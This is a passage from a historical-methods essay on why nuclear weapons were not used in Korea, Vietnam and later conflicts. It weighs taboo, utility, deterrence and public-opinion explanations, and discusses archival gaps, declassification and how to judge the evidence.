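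Moral qualms may explain why the United States was not ready to use nuclear weapons on the battlefield in Korea, but that claim needs evidence of its own. Armies often take years to absorb a new weapon, and they want better conventional bombs whatever they think of nuclear ones. General James Gavin, who promoted battlefield nuclear weapons and believed that Korea had offered good targets, blamed the lack of readiness on moral qualms, but also on an old habit of thinking that nuclear weapons were only for strategic bombing. Budgets and planning files from the late 1940s are the documents most likely to settle the point, because they might show whether officials turned down battlefield weapons out of revulsion or because they had other priorities. Without such documents, any evidence that nuclear weapons had little military use can be counted as evidence of a taboo.

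Another reason not to take statements about targets at face value is that, as Tannenwald notices, officers who favoured nuclear use in Korea tended to see good targets and those who opposed it tended to see none. Few said that the targets were excellent but the United States should leave them alone, or that a strike would be justified if there were something to hit. An adviser who said there were "no suitable targets" may therefore have been giving his real reason for opposing nuclear use, or an excuse. The few people who broke the pattern are better witnesses, because their judgement of the targets can't simply have followed from the policy they favoured.

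Valentine thinks the influence runs the other way, from low utility to something that resembles a taboo. In his account, leaders with a new nuclear arsenal search hard for ways to use it and are disappointed. They write their conclusions into military doctrine, which later officers take for granted. After a generation nobody raises the nuclear option, and an outsider may mistake a settled technical judgement for a moral one.

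### Silence and nondecisions

Tannenwald's account predicts that leaders will invoke the taboo while it is growing, and won't discuss using nuclear weapons at all once it is strong enough. Leaders would also be silent if doctrine had already settled the question, or if no one had ever thought nuclear weapons would be useful. Valentine's report that Soviet leaders never considered a role for nuclear weapons in their war in Afghanistan therefore fits all three explanations.

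Political scientists had met this problem when studying American cities. In the early 1960s Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticised scholars who measured power by watching who won open disputes. They argued that powerful groups can also keep an issue from being raised, and called the result a "nondecision". If nobody in a factory town complains about the smoke, the residents may be content, or they may think complaining is useless or dangerous. Raymond Wolfinger replied in 1971 that nondecisions were extremely hard to study. Countless things fail to happen in a city every day, and an observer who calls one of them suppressed may only be showing what he thinks people should have wanted.

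Wolfinger's objection applies to nuclear weapons with little change. Scholars will think the silence needs a special explanation only if they believe that a nuclear strike would have helped the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

Bachrach and Baratz's partial answer was to look for a grievance. If nobody wanted the issue raised, even privately, they presumed that people agreed. The nuclear equivalent is to find someone who did want to raise the option and see how colleagues reacted. If colleagues merely thought the option useless, they should have given a technical answer, perhaps with little interest. If there was a taboo, they should have been shocked, or the person's career should have suffered, before anyone had checked whether the idea would work. If they feared public opinion, they should have worried most about a leak.

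Washington quickly shut down Westmoreland's secret study of nuclear options for defending the base at Khe Sanh because it feared that the press would find out. Rumours spread anyway, the public outcry was loud, and President Johnson was furious about the loose talk. By itself, this points more to public opinion than to taboo. But Tannenwald also found that Johnson did not want to face a nuclear decision and kept asking his generals to assure him that conventional forces could hold the base. Any of the four explanations could account for this.

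The absence of something from the record is evidence only where we would expect it to appear. Bennett and Checkel give the example of the search for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq after 2003. The failure to find any was convincing because large weapons programmes would have left papers and equipment behind, and the searchers had the access to find them. Similarly, the absence of a nuclear option means little in a memo about resupplying one garrison, but would mean more in a list of every conceivable way to win the war, provided that the list survives and the government has released all of it.

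One such list exists for Vietnam. In September 1967 the deputy to Johnson's national security adviser listed seven military measures that might bring faster progress. The last was to use low-yield nuclear weapons to create a wasteland in the southern part of North Vietnam, and he marked it "virtually unthinkable". If this was a taboo, it was evidently not yet strong enough to keep him from mentioning the option. The entry is still interesting because Tannenwald quotes no military reason alongside the dismissal.

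### Four tests for a piece of evidence

Bennett and Checkel use four tests that the political scientist Stephen Van Evera devised for judging evidence. The tests depend on how certain a piece of evidence is to exist if an explanation is true, and how rare it would be if the explanation were false.

| Test | If the explanation is true, the trace is | If it is false, the trace is | Finding the trace | Not finding it |
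|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | fairly likely | somewhat less likely | helps a little | hurts a little |
| Hoop | almost certain | still common | helps a little | nearly rules the explanation out |
| Smoking gun | possible | very rare | helps a great deal | hurts a little |
| Doubly decisive | almost certain | very rare | helps a great deal | nearly rules the explanation out |

The nuclear record is full of "straws in the wind", evidence that fits more than one explanation. In March 1968 a group of officials and elder statesmen met to discuss military options in Vietnam and concluded, with no evident discussion, that the use of atomic weapons was "unthinkable". People under a taboo would use that word, but so might people who thought the idea militarily absurd or politically ruinous.

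A hoop test can rule out explanations. If the United States held back in Korea because it had too few bombs, then bombs must have been scarce at the time. The explanation passes for 1950, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the stockpile too small to risk in Asia while Europe might need it. It fails for 1953, when scarcity no longer limited what Eisenhower could do. Passing in 1950 proves little, since bombs would have been scarce then whatever Truman thought about using them.

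Cohen's account of his 1965 briefing to State Department planners is close to a smoking gun. He described imaginary weapons that would use a nuclear explosion only to propel metal projectiles or a large conventional payload, so the target would suffer conventional effects. In one version, the nuclear explosion would take place inside the United States. The planners found the physics intriguing but remained unanimously opposed. Fear for civilians and doubts about military value are unlikely to explain their opposition, because Cohen had designed the examples to remove both. They were apparently objecting to the nuclear explosion itself.

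The story has weaknesses: Cohen told it years later, he had been promoting the idea, and the planners didn't control the bomb. He also says the planners objected "from a political point of view", so they may have been thinking of how others would react. The briefing is therefore strong evidence against the utility explanation for these officials, but it doesn't distinguish between the taboo and opinion explanations.

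No known nuclear document is doubly decisive, though we can imagine one that comes close. In it, an adviser offers Nixon a nuclear strike on a North Vietnamese railway in 1969 and convinces him that it would work and that nobody would ever find out who did it. Nixon should say yes if only the fear of an outcry was holding him back, and no if he thought nuclear use was wrong. Tannenwald sees little reason to think he would have refused a strike that he could keep as secret as his bombing of Cambodia. But a yes would fit deterrence as well as fear of an outcry, because an enemy can't retaliate for a strike it can't trace.

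The strength of a piece of evidence depends on its setting. Bennett and Checkel point out that a smoking gun in a suspect's hand means less if the murder took place at a shooting range. They also care more about how well evidence separates the explanations than about how much of it there is. Ten memos complaining about the lack of targets in Korea would be little stronger as evidence than one if all ten relied on the same staff study.

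### Splitting the explanations further

Broad explanations make vague predictions, so it helps to divide them. Deterrence has separate mechanisms of cost and credibility, and moral restraint likewise has two possible sources. One is the taboo proper, a rule against the weapon itself. The other is noncombatant immunity, a much older rule that armies must not aim at civilians or kill them out of proportion to the military gain.

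The two moral rules usually agree, because most nuclear strikes would kill many civilians, so some of the best-known moral statements are ambiguous. Truman later said of the pressure to bomb Chinese cities, "I could not bring myself to order the slaughter of 25,000,000". Dean Rusk, then a State Department official and later secretary of state, said that all-out war would have meant the mass destruction of Chinese cities, and that Americans would have worn "the mark of Cain" for generations. Tannenwald uses both remarks in her case for the taboo. But both men were talking about the number of dead, and their objection would also apply to burning the same cities with ordinary bombs. We can't tell from these remarks what either man would have said about a small nuclear bomb on a remote airfield. The planners in Cohen's audience, who rejected a nuclear explosion with conventional effects, are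 better evidence for a rule against the weapon.

These mechanisms make different predictions about small, accurate nuclear weapons. The American B61-12 bomb, for example, has settings from 50 kilotons down to 0.3, and the lowest is a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

| Mechanism | Effect of small, accurate weapons on the chance of use | What an adviser would ask or say |
|---|---|---|
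| Cost of retaliation | Higher, if leaders expect the reply to be small too | How much damage could the enemy do in return? |
| Credibility of the threat | Lower, because enemies find the threat easier to believe | Will they believe that we would fire? |
| Rule against the weapon | Little or no change | It is still a nuclear weapon |
| Noncombatant immunity | Higher, if few civilians would die | How many civilians are near the target? |
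| Argument over which rule applies | Depends on who wins the argument | This is the more humane choice |

Credibility could also have the opposite effect from the one in the table. If the weapons were accurate enough to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, their owner might be tempted to strike first, and the enemy might fire early for fear of losing those forces.

In the last row's explanation, people argue about moral rules and reinterpret them. In the 1980s American Catholic bishops condemned nuclear deterrence because it relied on mass slaughter. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter replied that the same concern for civilians was a reason to build more precise weapons. If moral argument works like this, a strong rule against killing civilians could weaken the rule against the bomb, and nobody can forecast the result from the strength of either rule.

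For a historian, the most useful papers here are those that gave leaders a choice of weapons. If an adviser rejected a large nuclear bomb but accepted a small one for the same target, the rule against nuclear weapons was not his reason for rejecting the large one.

### Studying the people who wanted to use the bomb

Valentine examines whether leaders' advocacy of nuclear use depended on how they saw the war. His theory is that leaders favour a nuclear strike to the extent that they think it would be decisive, meaning it would settle the conflict on good terms or prevent a major strategic loss in a way that conventional weapons could not. If a taboo held leaders back, their advocacy should depend much less on these prospects.

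He chose wars in which a nuclear state fought a non-nuclear enemy and failed to achieve its main aims. The wars had to last long enough to produce many decisions and leave good records, and he wanted at least one nuclear state besides the United States. His three cases are Korea, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan.

Comparing advisers in the same room is useful because they often disagreed. They faced the same enemy, had the same bombs and ran the same risk of retaliation, so none of those things can directly explain why one adviser wanted a strike and another didn't. The researcher can look for what did differ, such as their estimates of the military result or their moral views.

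Valentine finds that leaders searched seriously for uses early on and usually failed to find good ones. They did identify some circumstances in which nuclear weapons would be a great help:

- massed enemy troops who threatened to turn the war
- air bases that had to be destroyed quickly
- fortified command posts

He finds no significant concern about moral qualms. Leaders did worry about a public outcry, but he thinks they expected most of it, at least in the United States, to come from fear that nuclear use would make the world more dangerous. He also argues that generals were keen on nuclear weapons at first and lost interest as doctrine settled, while civilian leaders' interest rose and fell with public opinion and crises. After the attacks of September 2001, for instance, members of the Bush administration wanted a larger role for small nuclear weapons, but military leaders were much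 less enthusiastic. He thinks a taboo would have affected both groups in much the same way. That is doubtful, since a moral belief can spread faster in one profession than in another.

He could criticise Tannenwald for counting rival explanations as part of her own, but his account does the same. He says that leaders opposed an indecisive strike partly because allies would lose confidence in the United States. But allies might have lost confidence because they thought nuclear use was wrong, in which case the taboo partly explains the restraint. A leader's stated view of whether a strike would be decisive may also be an excuse, like the lack of targets in Korea. In Afghanistan, no Soviet leader considered using the bomb, so there was no advocacy to compare, and his third case has the same lack of variation he had set out to avoid.

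Tannenwald found moral concern that influenced American decisions in Korea and Vietnam, while Valentine studied many of the same decisions and found almost none. More reading of the same kind is unlikely to settle their disagreement. They would do better to agree in advance on which documents would count as evidence for each side.

### Documents worth looking for

The best document would record a leader refusing a strike that he believed would work and would bring no retaliation. A story from the Korean War comes close. After the largest American conventional bomb barely scarred a dam on the Yalu River, the air force chief, General Hoyt Vandenberg, reported that only nuclear weapons could destroy it. Rusk recalled that Truman refused to use them. But the Yalu is the border with China, so Truman had reason to fear a wider war, and Rusk didn't say why Truman refused.

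A leader's refusal to consider nuclear weapons before any study of feasibility also suggests a taboo, because a leader worried about utility would want to know whether they would work. In October 1990 Richard Cheney, the defence secretary, asked General Colin Powell about nuclear options against Iraq. By his own account, Powell replied, "Let's not even think about nukes". The reply fits a taboo, but after forty years of planning a general might think he already knew what a study would find.

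Leaders sometimes say what would lead them to use nuclear weapons. In April 1951 General Matthew Ridgway received authority for an atomic strike if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea, so Washington's restraint had a limit. Rusk later wrote that he would never have taken part in ordering a nuclear first strike, except possibly against a massive Soviet invasion of Western Europe. President George H. W. Bush decided in December 1990 not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq attacked with chemical weapons. Ridgway's orders and Rusk's exception count against an absolute taboo, but not against one that allows exceptions when the stakes are high enough. Bush's decision fits either a stronger taboo or confidence in his conventional forces.

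An order not to plan is hard to reconcile with the utility explanation, since officials rarely need to forbid something useless. The reason given for the order, such as the fear of leaks over Khe Sanh, also matters a great deal.

Dissenters who resented the nuclear taboo are useful witnesses to it because they had no wish to make it look good. General K. D. Nichols, the Pentagon's leading promoter of nuclear weapons, proposed in late 1952 that the United States use them in the war against China to show its resolve. He wrote that he knew many Americans opposed such thinking "for idealistic, moral, or other reasons". Gavin complained that Washington had lacked the "moral courage" to strike good targets in 1950. But both men had lost the argument, so they may have blamed other people's squeamishness to avoid admitting that their own plans were weak.

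| Document | Explanation it would favour | What could weaken the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a strike judged effective and safe from retaliation | Taboo or opinion, over deterrence and utility | The leader may not have believed the advice |
| Refusal before any feasibility study | Taboo, over utility; opinion if the leader feared that a study would leak | Earlier studies may have settled the question |
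| Statement of what would change the decision | Deterrence if the condition is a lower risk of retaliation, utility if it is a better target, opinion if it is a friendlier public, taboo if nothing would change it | The speaker may name a condition that he expects never to be met |
| Orders not to plan | Taboo if the order rejects the idea itself, opinion if it cites leaks or protests | A commander may only be saving his staff's time |
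| Dissent by someone who resented the taboo | Taboo or opinion, over utility | The dissenter may be excusing the failure of a weak proposal |

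## Getting the record and judging what is missing

For a historian to find, for example, a record of a president refusing a workable strike, somebody must have raised the matter, and somebody must have written down the discussion and kept the paper. A government must then have released it, preferably in full, and a researcher must have noticed it. Different people control each step, and they let some kinds of evidence through more readily than others.

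| Step | Who controls it | What is most likely to go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken | Leaders, and the aides who decide what reaches them | Options that everyone rejects without discussion, and proposals that aides head off |
| Written down | Note-takers and the speakers themselves | Telephone calls, and remarks that would look bad in a leak |
| Kept | The officials who hold the paper | Sensitive studies meant for one or two readers |
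| Released | Every agency that claims an interest in the contents | War plans, targets, storage sites and intelligence |
| Released whole | The individual reviewer | Weapon details, and what allies said in confidence |
| Read | Historians and journalists | Open papers that nobody has asked for or publicised |

These losses affect the rival explanations differently. *Dubious Secrets* (Richelson, Burr and Blanton 2003) describes nuclear targeting, war plans and old storage sites as "classification icons", subjects that reviewers keep secret by reflex. In a 1979 paper on targeting, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and long-range missiles, marked as top secret the observation that the Soviet Union had gained a secure means of retaliation in the 1960s. The deterrence explanation depends on evidence about retaliation and targets, and much of that evidence is in such files.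 Remarks about morality or world opinion are more common in the minutes of political meetings, which have fewer military details to protect. A partly declassified archive therefore probably makes talk of a nuclear taboo look more important than it was.

The bias isn't all in one direction, because officials guard high-level conversations as well. In March 1970 Nixon told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, that he was ready to use "anything" against North Vietnam, then corrected himself to "everything short of nuclear weapons". The record of that call shows a president ruling out the bomb in private, but the government didn't release it until 2023.

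### Papers that nobody wrote or kept

Some officials avoid writing things down. In the Miller Center's *Richard B. Cheney Oral History*, recorded in March 2000, Cheney says he was "very leery about putting anything down on paper". He had seen colleagues ruined in the Nixon administration, and he thought that he and his boss, Donald Rumsfeld, had survived partly because they left few written records. He also kept no diary. A historian who finds few memos by Cheney on a subject therefore can't conclude that he had no views on it.

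The Gulf War also provides an example of a destroyed document. In late 1990, Cheney wanted to know how the United States might respond if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons. He says he had to ask several times before the military staff did any planning. He asked how many tactical nuclear weapons, small ones for battlefield use, it would take to destroy one division of the Iraqi Republican Guard. The Cipher Brief, a national security website, quotes him in the interview as saying the answer was 17, "or at least that is what I was told". Powell wrote in his memoir that he had the study destroyed. The journalist Peter Baker, in a passage reproduced on the website 911plus, says Powell did so because the idea was so sensitive.

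We therefore have the number but not the reasoning behind it. A count of 17 fits the utility explanation, since a weapon is of little use if it takes 17 to stop one division. But Powell disliked tactical nuclear weapons and was pressing Cheney to rid the Army of them. His staff may have reached 17 honestly, or they may have chosen assumptions that would discourage Cheney. The study would probably have let a historian check which, because it should have given the size of the bombs and the spacing of the tanks.

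The episode also changes how the Gulf War should be classified. Bennett treats it as borderline because he finds no evidence that President Bush authorized nuclear planning, and Cheney doesn't recall discussing the study with Bush. But Bennett's criteria also count a study that a top official orders during a crisis, and he treats a defence secretary as a top official in the Berlin crisis of 1948. On that reading, the Gulf War belongs on his main list, which would no longer end in 1973. The evidence for reclassifying it is the recollections of two men, either of whom could have chosen not to share what he remembered.

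### How the United States releases nuclear records

Most American government secrets are secret because an official decided to classify them, but under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, nuclear information is secret from the moment it exists. The law has since produced two categories. "Restricted data" concerns the production of nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. "Formerly restricted data", which is still secret despite its name, concerns the military use of the weapons, such as where they were stationed.

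For other secrets, President Clinton ordered agencies in 1995 to open most records once they were 25 years old, with exceptions for intelligence sources, codes and war plans still in effect. Researchers who don't want to wait can file a request under the Freedom of Information Act or ask for a "mandatory declassification review" of a specific document. If an agency refuses a review, they can appeal as a last resort to a panel drawn from several agencies. The panel has sometimes overruled agencies, as when it released Eisenhower's instructions authorizing nuclear use in advance.

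An agency can censor a document it did not write. In 1963 a State Department task force discussed arms control in the Middle East. The Defense Department had no part in it, but when it reviewed the minutes decades later, it cut every reference to Israel's nuclear programme. The National Archives, which holds the papers, has no power to contest such cuts. This account comes from the National Security Archive (2023), a private research group that requests secret records and publishes them. The group campaigns for openness, so its complaints may be one-sided. It also reports that the government's declassification centre had a backlog of twelve years and needed at least 70 more full-time staff to start reducing it.

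When George W. Bush left office in 2009, about 400 million pages of classified records had passed the thirty-year mark without release, according to Columbia Magazine's *The Ghost Files*. In 2025, a new request at the Reagan presidential library joined a queue of 6,000.

Many historians start with *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's published selection of diplomatic papers, which runs to more than 450 volumes. A 1991 law requires the series to be "thorough, accurate, and reliable" and to appear within thirty years of the events, but it is well behind that deadline. The deadline for the Gulf War passed in 2021, and in 2025 most of the work was still on the Reagan and first Bush presidencies. One of the department's historians wrote in War on the Rocks that she had begun her latest volume almost exactly fourteen years earlier.

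A committee of nine outside scholars is supposed to oversee the series. In April 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all nine without giving a reason, and the committee cancelled its remaining meetings that year. By November the department said it was vetting candidates to replace them. Members need a security clearance, which generally takes a year or longer, so anyone chosen at the end of 2025 might not start before the end of 2026.

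### Withdrawing what was already open

A released document can become secret again. In 1999 the CIA, the Defense Department and other agencies complained that the State Department had opened some of its files without asking them. Their staff began removing papers from the shelves of the National Archives. Matthew Aid, in *Declassification in Reverse*, reports that by January 2006 they had withdrawn about 9,500 documents, or more than 55,500 pages, without telling the public or the historians who used the files. Aid found out because he asked for some boxes in late 2005 and could not get them.

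The reviewers read 6.1 million pages one by one and removed fewer than one in a hundred, but not at random. Many of the papers Aid identified were embarrassing to the intelligence agencies, although the rules forbid classifying documents for that reason. One recorded how badly the agencies had misjudged whether China would enter the Korean War in 1950. Reviewers also removed most of a State Department intelligence file on Truman's dismissal of MacArthur in 1951. After the withdrawals, anyone studying Korea in those years had fewer records to work with than researchers had a decade before. But eight of Aid's fifteen examples were still available in published volumes or an electronic database.

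Under a separate programme, which Congress approved in 1998 through the Kyl-Lott Amendment, the Energy Department searched open files for nuclear secrets. It withheld some documents for twenty years, including telegrams about the return of Okinawa to Japan that did not mention nuclear weapons.

In the most recent case, the US government removed pages from a published book. In November 1983 NATO staffs practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. An American general, Leonard Perroots, later reported that Soviet air forces in Central Europe went on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The State Department published his report in February 2021 in a volume on the Soviet Union. The volume disappeared from the department's website in 2022, and officials cited "technical reasons", according to the National Security Archive.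 When it came back in January 2025, fifteen pages on Able Archer were missing.

The journalist Nate Jones reported the deletion in *State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History* (The Washington Post, November 2025). Jones had himself sued the CIA for a copy of Perroots's original report and lost, and the department told him that it had removed the pages because the courts had upheld the CIA's refusal. That justification is weak. The National Security Archive (2025), which had made the request, points out that the case concerned one document, while the deleted pages contained others, and that the appeals court said nothing about removing published material.

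Jones and a colleague compared every volume on the department's website with an earlier saved copy and found no other such deletions. The missing pages are still available from the National Security Archive, so historians have lost very little so far. The pages matter mainly to the luck explanation, because Perroots asked what might have happened if American forces had gone on alert in response. Researchers who rely on an official volume should now save a dated copy of it.

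### Comparing differently censored copies

Declassification reviewers are inconsistent, and the historian Marc Trachtenberg uses this to study what they cut. Copies of the same memo often survive in several archives, and different people review them in different years and black out different passages. Trachtenberg compares the copies and marks every passage that appears in one but is missing from another, so he can read what a reviewer wanted to hide. If the cuts in many documents follow a pattern, he has an idea of what the still-secret passages contain and how the open record misleads.

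Trachtenberg expects a pattern in what is missing because declassification is "inevitably a political process", as he puts it in a passage quoted in *History as data science* (2015). In *Declassification Analysis*, he lists more than forty documents from 1945 to 1963 that exist in at least two versions, many of them about nuclear policy. A March 1962 proposal for NATO's nuclear forces exists in five versions. The newest version is not always the fullest. For example, the US government released a record of one conversation between Eisenhower and Dulles in 1982, and published a more heavily censored version ten years later.

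Comparing two releases of the same record can show what was withheld. In 1994 the State Department published the record of a February 1962 conversation between President Kennedy and Dirk Stikker, the secretary general of NATO, with several passages on Germany cut. The full text, which the National Archives released some years later, shows that Stikker told Kennedy he saw "real indications" that West Germany might seek its own nuclear weapons, and that Moscow might treat this as a cause for war. Kennedy said they both wanted to prevent it. Energy Department reviewers withdrew the full copy from public access in the early 2000s, and it became available again only recently.

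The document contains no weapon designs, war plans or storage sites. The 1994 redactions hid an awkward conversation about an ally. If reviewers often protect allies like this, the open record will understate how much Washington worried about allied governments, and the opinion explanation rests partly on that worry. One document can't establish the pattern, but researchers can check others for similar redactions.

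A difference between copies may also mean nothing. In a 1974 report on terrorism, a CIA officer included a joke about a plot to sabotage the Christmas flight of the "Government of the North Pole". One reviewer released the joke in 1997 and another withheld it in 1999. Richelson and colleagues cite this as an example of how subjective the reviews are. The method needs many documents because a historian who assumes every redaction has a motive will sometimes be wrong.

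Columbia University's Declassification Engine compares copies of the same document by computer. According to History Lab's *How The Declassification Engine Caught America's Most Redacted*, the researchers took about 117,000 documents from a commercial database of declassified papers. Alexander Rush, then a doctoral student, wrote a program that compared the images and words of the pages. It found over five thousand passages that reviewers had blacked out in one copy and left readable in another.

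The team then asked which people's names were most likely to be blacked out during Eisenhower's presidency. They compared each name's frequency in the censored passages with its frequency overall, because a simple count would have favoured names that appear everywhere, such as the secretary of state's. Ismet Inönü, a Turkish opposition leader, came first, with 5 of his 32 mentions in censored text. Willy Brandt, the mayor of Berlin, had 15 of 142. All but one of the top ten were foreigners, which fits the Kennedy example. However, the counts are small, and the team warns of misspellings and double counting.

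Both methods recover only passages that at least one reviewer was willing to release, so they miss those that every reviewer cut, which are likely to be the most sensitive. The Columbia list also provides no direct evidence about nuclear non-use. But a researcher could run the same count on words such as "atomic", "retaliation" and "immoral" to test whether reviewers remove talk of targets more often than talk of right and wrong.

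### What the Fracture Jaw papers changed

Westmoreland's secret plan for nuclear weapons in Vietnam was code-named Fracture Jaw. By the mid-2000s historians knew that the planning had taken place in early 1968 and that Johnson had stopped it. The government declassified more memos in 2014, according to Task & Purpose's *The Top American General In Vietnam Considered Using Nukes During The Siege*. They became front-page news only in October 2018, when The New York Times reported on a new book by the historian Michael Beschloss. Mark Bowden's own book had reported Westmoreland's interest in nuclear weapons sixteen months earlier, as he points out in *There's More to the Story of LBJ's Contemplation of Nuking Vietnam*, but few people had noticed.

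Milonopoulos (2018), in *How Close Did the United States Actually Get to Using Nuclear Weapons*, used papers from the Johnson presidential library to reconstruct the order of events:

- **31 January:** Robert Ginsburgh, a military aide at the White House, warned General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that the nuclear question would come up if Khe Sanh became desperate.
- **1 February:** Wheeler asked Westmoreland and Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the Pacific commander, whether there were suitable targets. Sharp replied that a group in Okinawa already had planning "well underway".
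- **2 February:** Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, told Johnson that he wanted to avoid a crisis in which the generals would ask for nuclear weapons. Johnson telephoned Wheeler that evening.
- **7 February:** Sharp judged that the plan had "the details necessary for implementation".
- **10 February:** With rumours in the press, Wheeler told Sharp not to send him any plans unless the Joint Chiefs asked for them or the situation became critical.
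- **12 February:** Sharp ordered Westmoreland to stop all planning and to make sure that nobody revealed it had ever happened.

The new papers made it much clearer that the planning had gone further than historians had realised and had started without the president's knowledge. They also show that the lack of a formal proposal can mean little. A historian who searched for a recommendation from the Joint Chiefs and a presidential refusal would find neither, although the commanders had a detailed plan. Rostow had advised Johnson to tell Wheeler privately that Wheeler had a duty to keep the nuclear question from coming up. On 16 February Johnson told the press that, as far as he was aware, the Joint Chiefs had never considered or recommended using nuclear weapons.

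The documents are much weaker evidence of motive. Milonopoulos found no contemporary record of how Johnson reacted on 2 February. He infers displeasure from an apologetic memo that Rostow wrote the next day, and the account of Johnson's fury comes from an aide's later recollection. Milonopoulos considers the episode something of a success for the taboo. It shows that Johnson very much wanted not to be asked, but after fifty years and two rounds of releases, the documents still don't show why.

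### Other countries' archives, and what interviews can replace

Despite these gaps, the American record is far better than what other nuclear states have released. Sergey Radchenko's history of American, Soviet and Chinese relations cites the *Foreign Relations* volumes 158 times. Historians often have to rely on American officials' accounts of Moscow and Beijing, and those officials were guessing at much of what they reported.

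The evidence on the Soviet side of Able Archer is typical. It includes intercepted signals, reports from a KGB officer spying for the British, and an article by a Soviet colonel in a confidential military journal. The colonel complained that NATO's 1983 exercises were hard to tell apart from preparations for a real attack. His article shows what officers were telling each other but not what the leadership believed, and the CIA admitted in a later study that it did not know how much of the "war scare" was real fear. Bennett thinks Chinese leaders may have asked in the 1950s whether Moscow would threaten or use nuclear weapons on their behalf in the Taiwan Strait, but he calls this less well documented than the American cases.

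Israel's policy is not to announce that it has nuclear weapons, and American secrecy helps to maintain it. Richelson and colleagues found that the CIA was withholding information about the Israeli programme going back to the 1960s. Researchers who can't get Israeli papers will therefore often be unable to get American papers about Israel either. Defeat in war can expose records that a government would have kept secret. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American forces captured documents showing that Saddam Hussein's government had taken the American nuclear arsenal very seriously.

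Interviews can fill some of the gaps by establishing that a lost document existed, as Cheney's did, or by recording conversations that nobody wrote down. They are less reliable for dates and exact words. Cheney admitted that his memory was fading and that he sometimes could not say whether an event belonged to the Ford or the Bush presidency. The Miller Center also let him revise the transcript and restrict any part of it before release. Even a witness without that control may be justifying himself, as memoir writers do.

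Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, recalled in 1988 that the president had thought Soviet fears were either paranoid or faked, and best ignored. In his diary for 18 November 1983, Reagan also called the Soviets paranoid, but he wrote that "we ought to tell them" nobody intended to attack. Without the diary, historians would have misunderstood what Reagan wanted to do. Interviews are more reliable when the interviewer can check them against secret files soon after the events. A presidential advisory board did this in 1990, when it conducted more than 75 interviews about the war scare and concluded that the Soviet fear had been real. It took twelve years to get the board's report released.

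### What finding nothing is worth

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an adviser proposed a nuclear strike in some war and the leader refused. She searches the open files and finds nothing. Silence is ambiguous in theory, but she can still estimate how much it should change her mind. Assume that a refused proposal had an 80 percent chance of being written down, that a written record had a 90 percent chance of being kept, and that a kept record had a 50 percent chance of being released. Then

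chance of seeing a refused proposal = 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.36

She would find nothing 64 percent of the time if someone had proposed a strike and been refused, and every time if nobody had proposed one, leaving aside forgeries and false memories. The likelihood ratio in favour of "never proposed" is therefore 1 / 0.64, or about 1.6 to 1. If she began with even odds, she should now think it 61 percent likely that nobody proposed a strike, which is a small change for work that may have taken years.

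| Assumption changed | Chance of seeing a refused proposal | Ratio in favour of "never proposed" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 95% released | 68% | 3.2 to 1 |
| Everything released | 72% | 3.6 to 1 |
| 95% released, but only 30% written down | 26% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 5% released | 4% | 1.04 to 1 |

Releasing more records helps only up to a point. Even a fully open archive gives a ratio of 3.6 to 1, because it can't restore what officials threw away or never wrote down. The fourth row is a particular problem for the taboo explanation. Officials are less likely to write down a nuclear proposal if they think it is shameful or dangerous to their careers, so a strong taboo makes the lack of a written proposal weaker evidence that nobody proposed a strike.

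The calculation assumes that a proposal leaves one trace, but most leave several. Fracture Jaw left cables, memos, meeting notes and an aide's memories, and Texas Tech University lists the *Letter from General Wheeler to Admiral Sharp and General Westmoreland* (1968) in a veterans' collection. If a proposal left three traces, each with an independent 36 percent chance of reaching the researcher, she would miss all three only 26 percent of the time, and the ratio would rise to 3.8 to 1. But the traces are seldom independent, because the same agency may review all of them, and an order like Sharp's is meant to suppress them all at once. The true ratio would then lie between 1.6 and 3.8.

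The same reasoning applies to lists of known cases. If only 36 percent of serious discussions of nuclear use became known, the twelve Bennett lists would mean there were about 33 in all. That estimate is probably too high, because events such as the Cuban missile crisis were too public to stay hidden, but Bennett does expect the true number of close calls to be higher than the known number.

The percentages are invented, and a researcher has to choose her own for each country and period. For American decisions in the 1950s and 1960s, which left many files and several copies of most papers, finding nothing can be moderately good evidence. For Israel in 1967 or 1991, the last row of the table is probably closer to the truth, and a researcher who finds nothing should keep almost the same odds she started with. The strength of Valentine's finding that Soviet leaders never considered nuclear weapons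 in Afghanistan is limited by how much of their discussions he or anyone else has been able to read.

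## Reading what leaders said

Even when a leader's words survive in full, he said them to somebody for a reason. A president may talk about nuclear weapons to frighten an enemy or calm an ally, to manage his own generals, or to look good in the history books. Before using a remark as evidence of why he held back, a researcher should ask four things about it:

- Who heard it? A remark to reporters also reaches the enemy, and a remark to an aide may reach reporters.
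- What did the speaker want those listeners to do or believe?
- Who recorded it, and how long afterwards? Notes made the same day usually beat a memoir, though a loyal note-taker may leave out what would embarrass his boss.
- Did it run against the speaker's interest? People seldom invent facts that hurt their own case.

The last question can greatly change the likelihood ratio. Suppose an official says that public opinion makes nuclear use impossible. If he welcomes the restraint, he might say this six times in ten when it is true and four times in ten when it is false, because saying it helps his side either way. The ratio is 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. An official who hates the restraint might also say it six times in ten when it is true, but perhaps only once in ten when it is false, which gives a ratio of 6. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how the same statement can be much stronger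 evidence when it comes from an official who dislikes the restraint.

Leaders have reasons to exaggerate both their willingness to use nuclear weapons and their reluctance. Eisenhower's policy of "massive retaliation" threatened nuclear attack in reply to Communist aggression, and such a threat works only if the enemy believes it. A president who privately hoped never to use the bomb would still have had to sound willing. Leaders need to sound reluctant when they address allies who fear becoming a battlefield, and often when they address posterity. In *Ambrose and Eisenhower* (History News Network, 2010), Timothy Rives, an archivist at Eisenhower's presidential library, describes how the former president and his family worked to protect his reputation in the 1960s. They sought out friendly journalists and a sympathetic historian to edit his papers. His son remarked that a friendly editor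 would find a way to include a flattering line from Churchill and an unfriendly one would bury it.

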